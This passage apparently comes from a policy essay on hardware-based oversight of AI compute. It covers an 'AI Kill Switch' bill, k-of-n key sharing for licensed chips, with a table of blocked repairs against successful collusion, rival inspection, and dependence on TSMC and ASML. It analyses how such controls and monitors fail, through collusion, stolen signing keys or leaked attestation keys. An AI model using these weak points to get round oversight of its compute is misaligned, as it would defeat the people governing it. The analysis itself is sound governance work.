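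This bill would give one official, the secretary, a lot of power. The secretary has to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement. A company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails, and the company has to go to court. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model offline for more than a week. To limit the harm, the bill requires the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and lists a backup system or an earlier version of the model among the possible measures.

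Critics doubt that the power would help. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that companies might do only the legal minimum, which he called "a sort of false baseline of safety" (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

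This arrangement depends very little on suppliers, because if a server maker went bankrupt, the company could run the same shutdown software on another maker's machines. But the arrangement depends heavily on American law. A developer outside the reach of American courts could ignore an order, and a later Congress could repeal the duty.

### Sharing the keys among five holders

Designers of licensed chips and guarantee processors would divide control of the keys among several holders so that no single government or company could misuse them. The difficulty is choosing how many holders must agree.

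Suppose five governments each hold one key. If all five must approve an update, four can't collude to install one without the fifth, but any one of them can block an urgent repair, whether out of malice, as a bargaining tactic or because it has lost its key. If three approvals are enough, updates can still be approved when two governments are absent, but any three can collude to install whatever they like.

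If k of n holders have to approve, the system withstands collusion by k − 1 of them and tolerates the absence of n − k. Adding the two gives:

(k − 1) + (n − k) = n − 1

With five holders, the number of colluders the scheme can withstand and the number of absences it can withstand always add up to four, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. The probabilities change much more sharply than these counts. The table assumes that each holder independently has a 10% chance of failing to sign a repair and a 10% chance of joining a plot.

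| Approvals needed | Colluders withstood | Absences tolerated | Chance that a repair is blocked | Chance that a plot succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 0 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.05% | 8.1% |

The first figure is 1 − 0.9^5, since all five governments have to sign. Governments don't act independently, which weakens the compromise of requiring three signatures out of five. If three of the five are close allies, they can agree among themselves to change the rules, and the other two can't stop them. Requiring four signatures would force the allies to win over one of the others, but it would also let those two block any repair by refusing together.

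Licences make the choice harder, because the chips stop if holders refuse to sign a licence, whereas they continue under the old rules if holders refuse to sign an update. If all five governments must approve each licence, any one of them can shut down the others' accelerators. If three approvals are enough, it takes three refusals to stop the chips.

Different decisions could have different thresholds. Three holders might be enough to renew a licence or approve a repair for 30 days, while a permanent change would need four. Three colluding holders could then do damage for a month, and the rules would have to stop them from extending it by repeatedly renewing the same temporary repair. Repairs are also hard to define. New code that fixes one vulnerability can introduce another, so the holders would want time to examine it before signing.

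### Open designs and other remedies

If a device's maker goes out of business, a published design helps another company take over production. The new company would need more than the published circuits, because a chip's physical layout is designed for one factory's manufacturing process and adapting it to another can take many months. Governments could pay for a second factory's version in advance, or require the maker to deposit its manufacturing files with a third party, as buyers of important software sometimes require for source code.

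An open design also doesn't determine who holds the keys used to certify devices. If the original maker certified every device, a replacement from a second maker would fail the security checks until the regulators agreed to accept the second maker's certificates. It would be safer for the regulators to certify devices themselves from the start.

Inspection by rivals, whether through random checks of devices or a gateway like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose, reduces the need to trust a foreign supplier. It doesn't require the rivals to agree on every update, as shared keys do, but the host country must let the inspectors in. Inspections under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Still, both sides knew that the inspections had ended, whereas a government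 with a stolen signing key could deceive the others for years.

Several suppliers are better than one if they can fail separately. Suppose three companies make compatible devices, and each has a 5% chance of being unable to deliver in a given year. If the causes are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%

But if all three use the same factory, and that factory has an additional 1% chance of closing, the chance that nobody can deliver rises about 80-fold, to about 1%. If it were a separate chip, a small guarantee processor could probably reduce this risk by using an older manufacturing process that factories in several countries offer.

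### Ordinary accelerators and their few makers

Commodity accelerators have much the same problem. Nvidia, AMD and Google design competing products, but all three rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which made over 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on a chip. A developer who chooses ordinary hardware can avoid depending on a small supplier of safety devices, but still depends on TSMC and ASML.

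Eastland reports that another measure in the US defence bill, the Match Act, would require companies such as the Dutch firm ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned the servicing.

A few chip companies also hold the signing keys. A software monitor that relies on the chip's attestation stops being credible if Nvidia's or AMD's keys leak, or if outsiders no longer trust the company that holds them. A monitor that only reads a model's output doesn't have this weakness, and a developer can move it to another company's accelerators with some engineering work.

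Losing TSMC would be a disaster for the AI industry, but it would do less harm to oversight than losing a small device maker. Existing accelerators would keep running with whatever monitoring they already had, and few new ones would appear, so the share without oversight would grow slowly. If only the device maker failed, data centres would keep adding accelerators without the device. The worst case for a treaty would be a loss that affected one side more than the other. If a war or an embargo cut off TSMC's chips while Chinese factories kept making their own, an oversight system built only into TSMC's chips would cover less of the world's new computing power each year.
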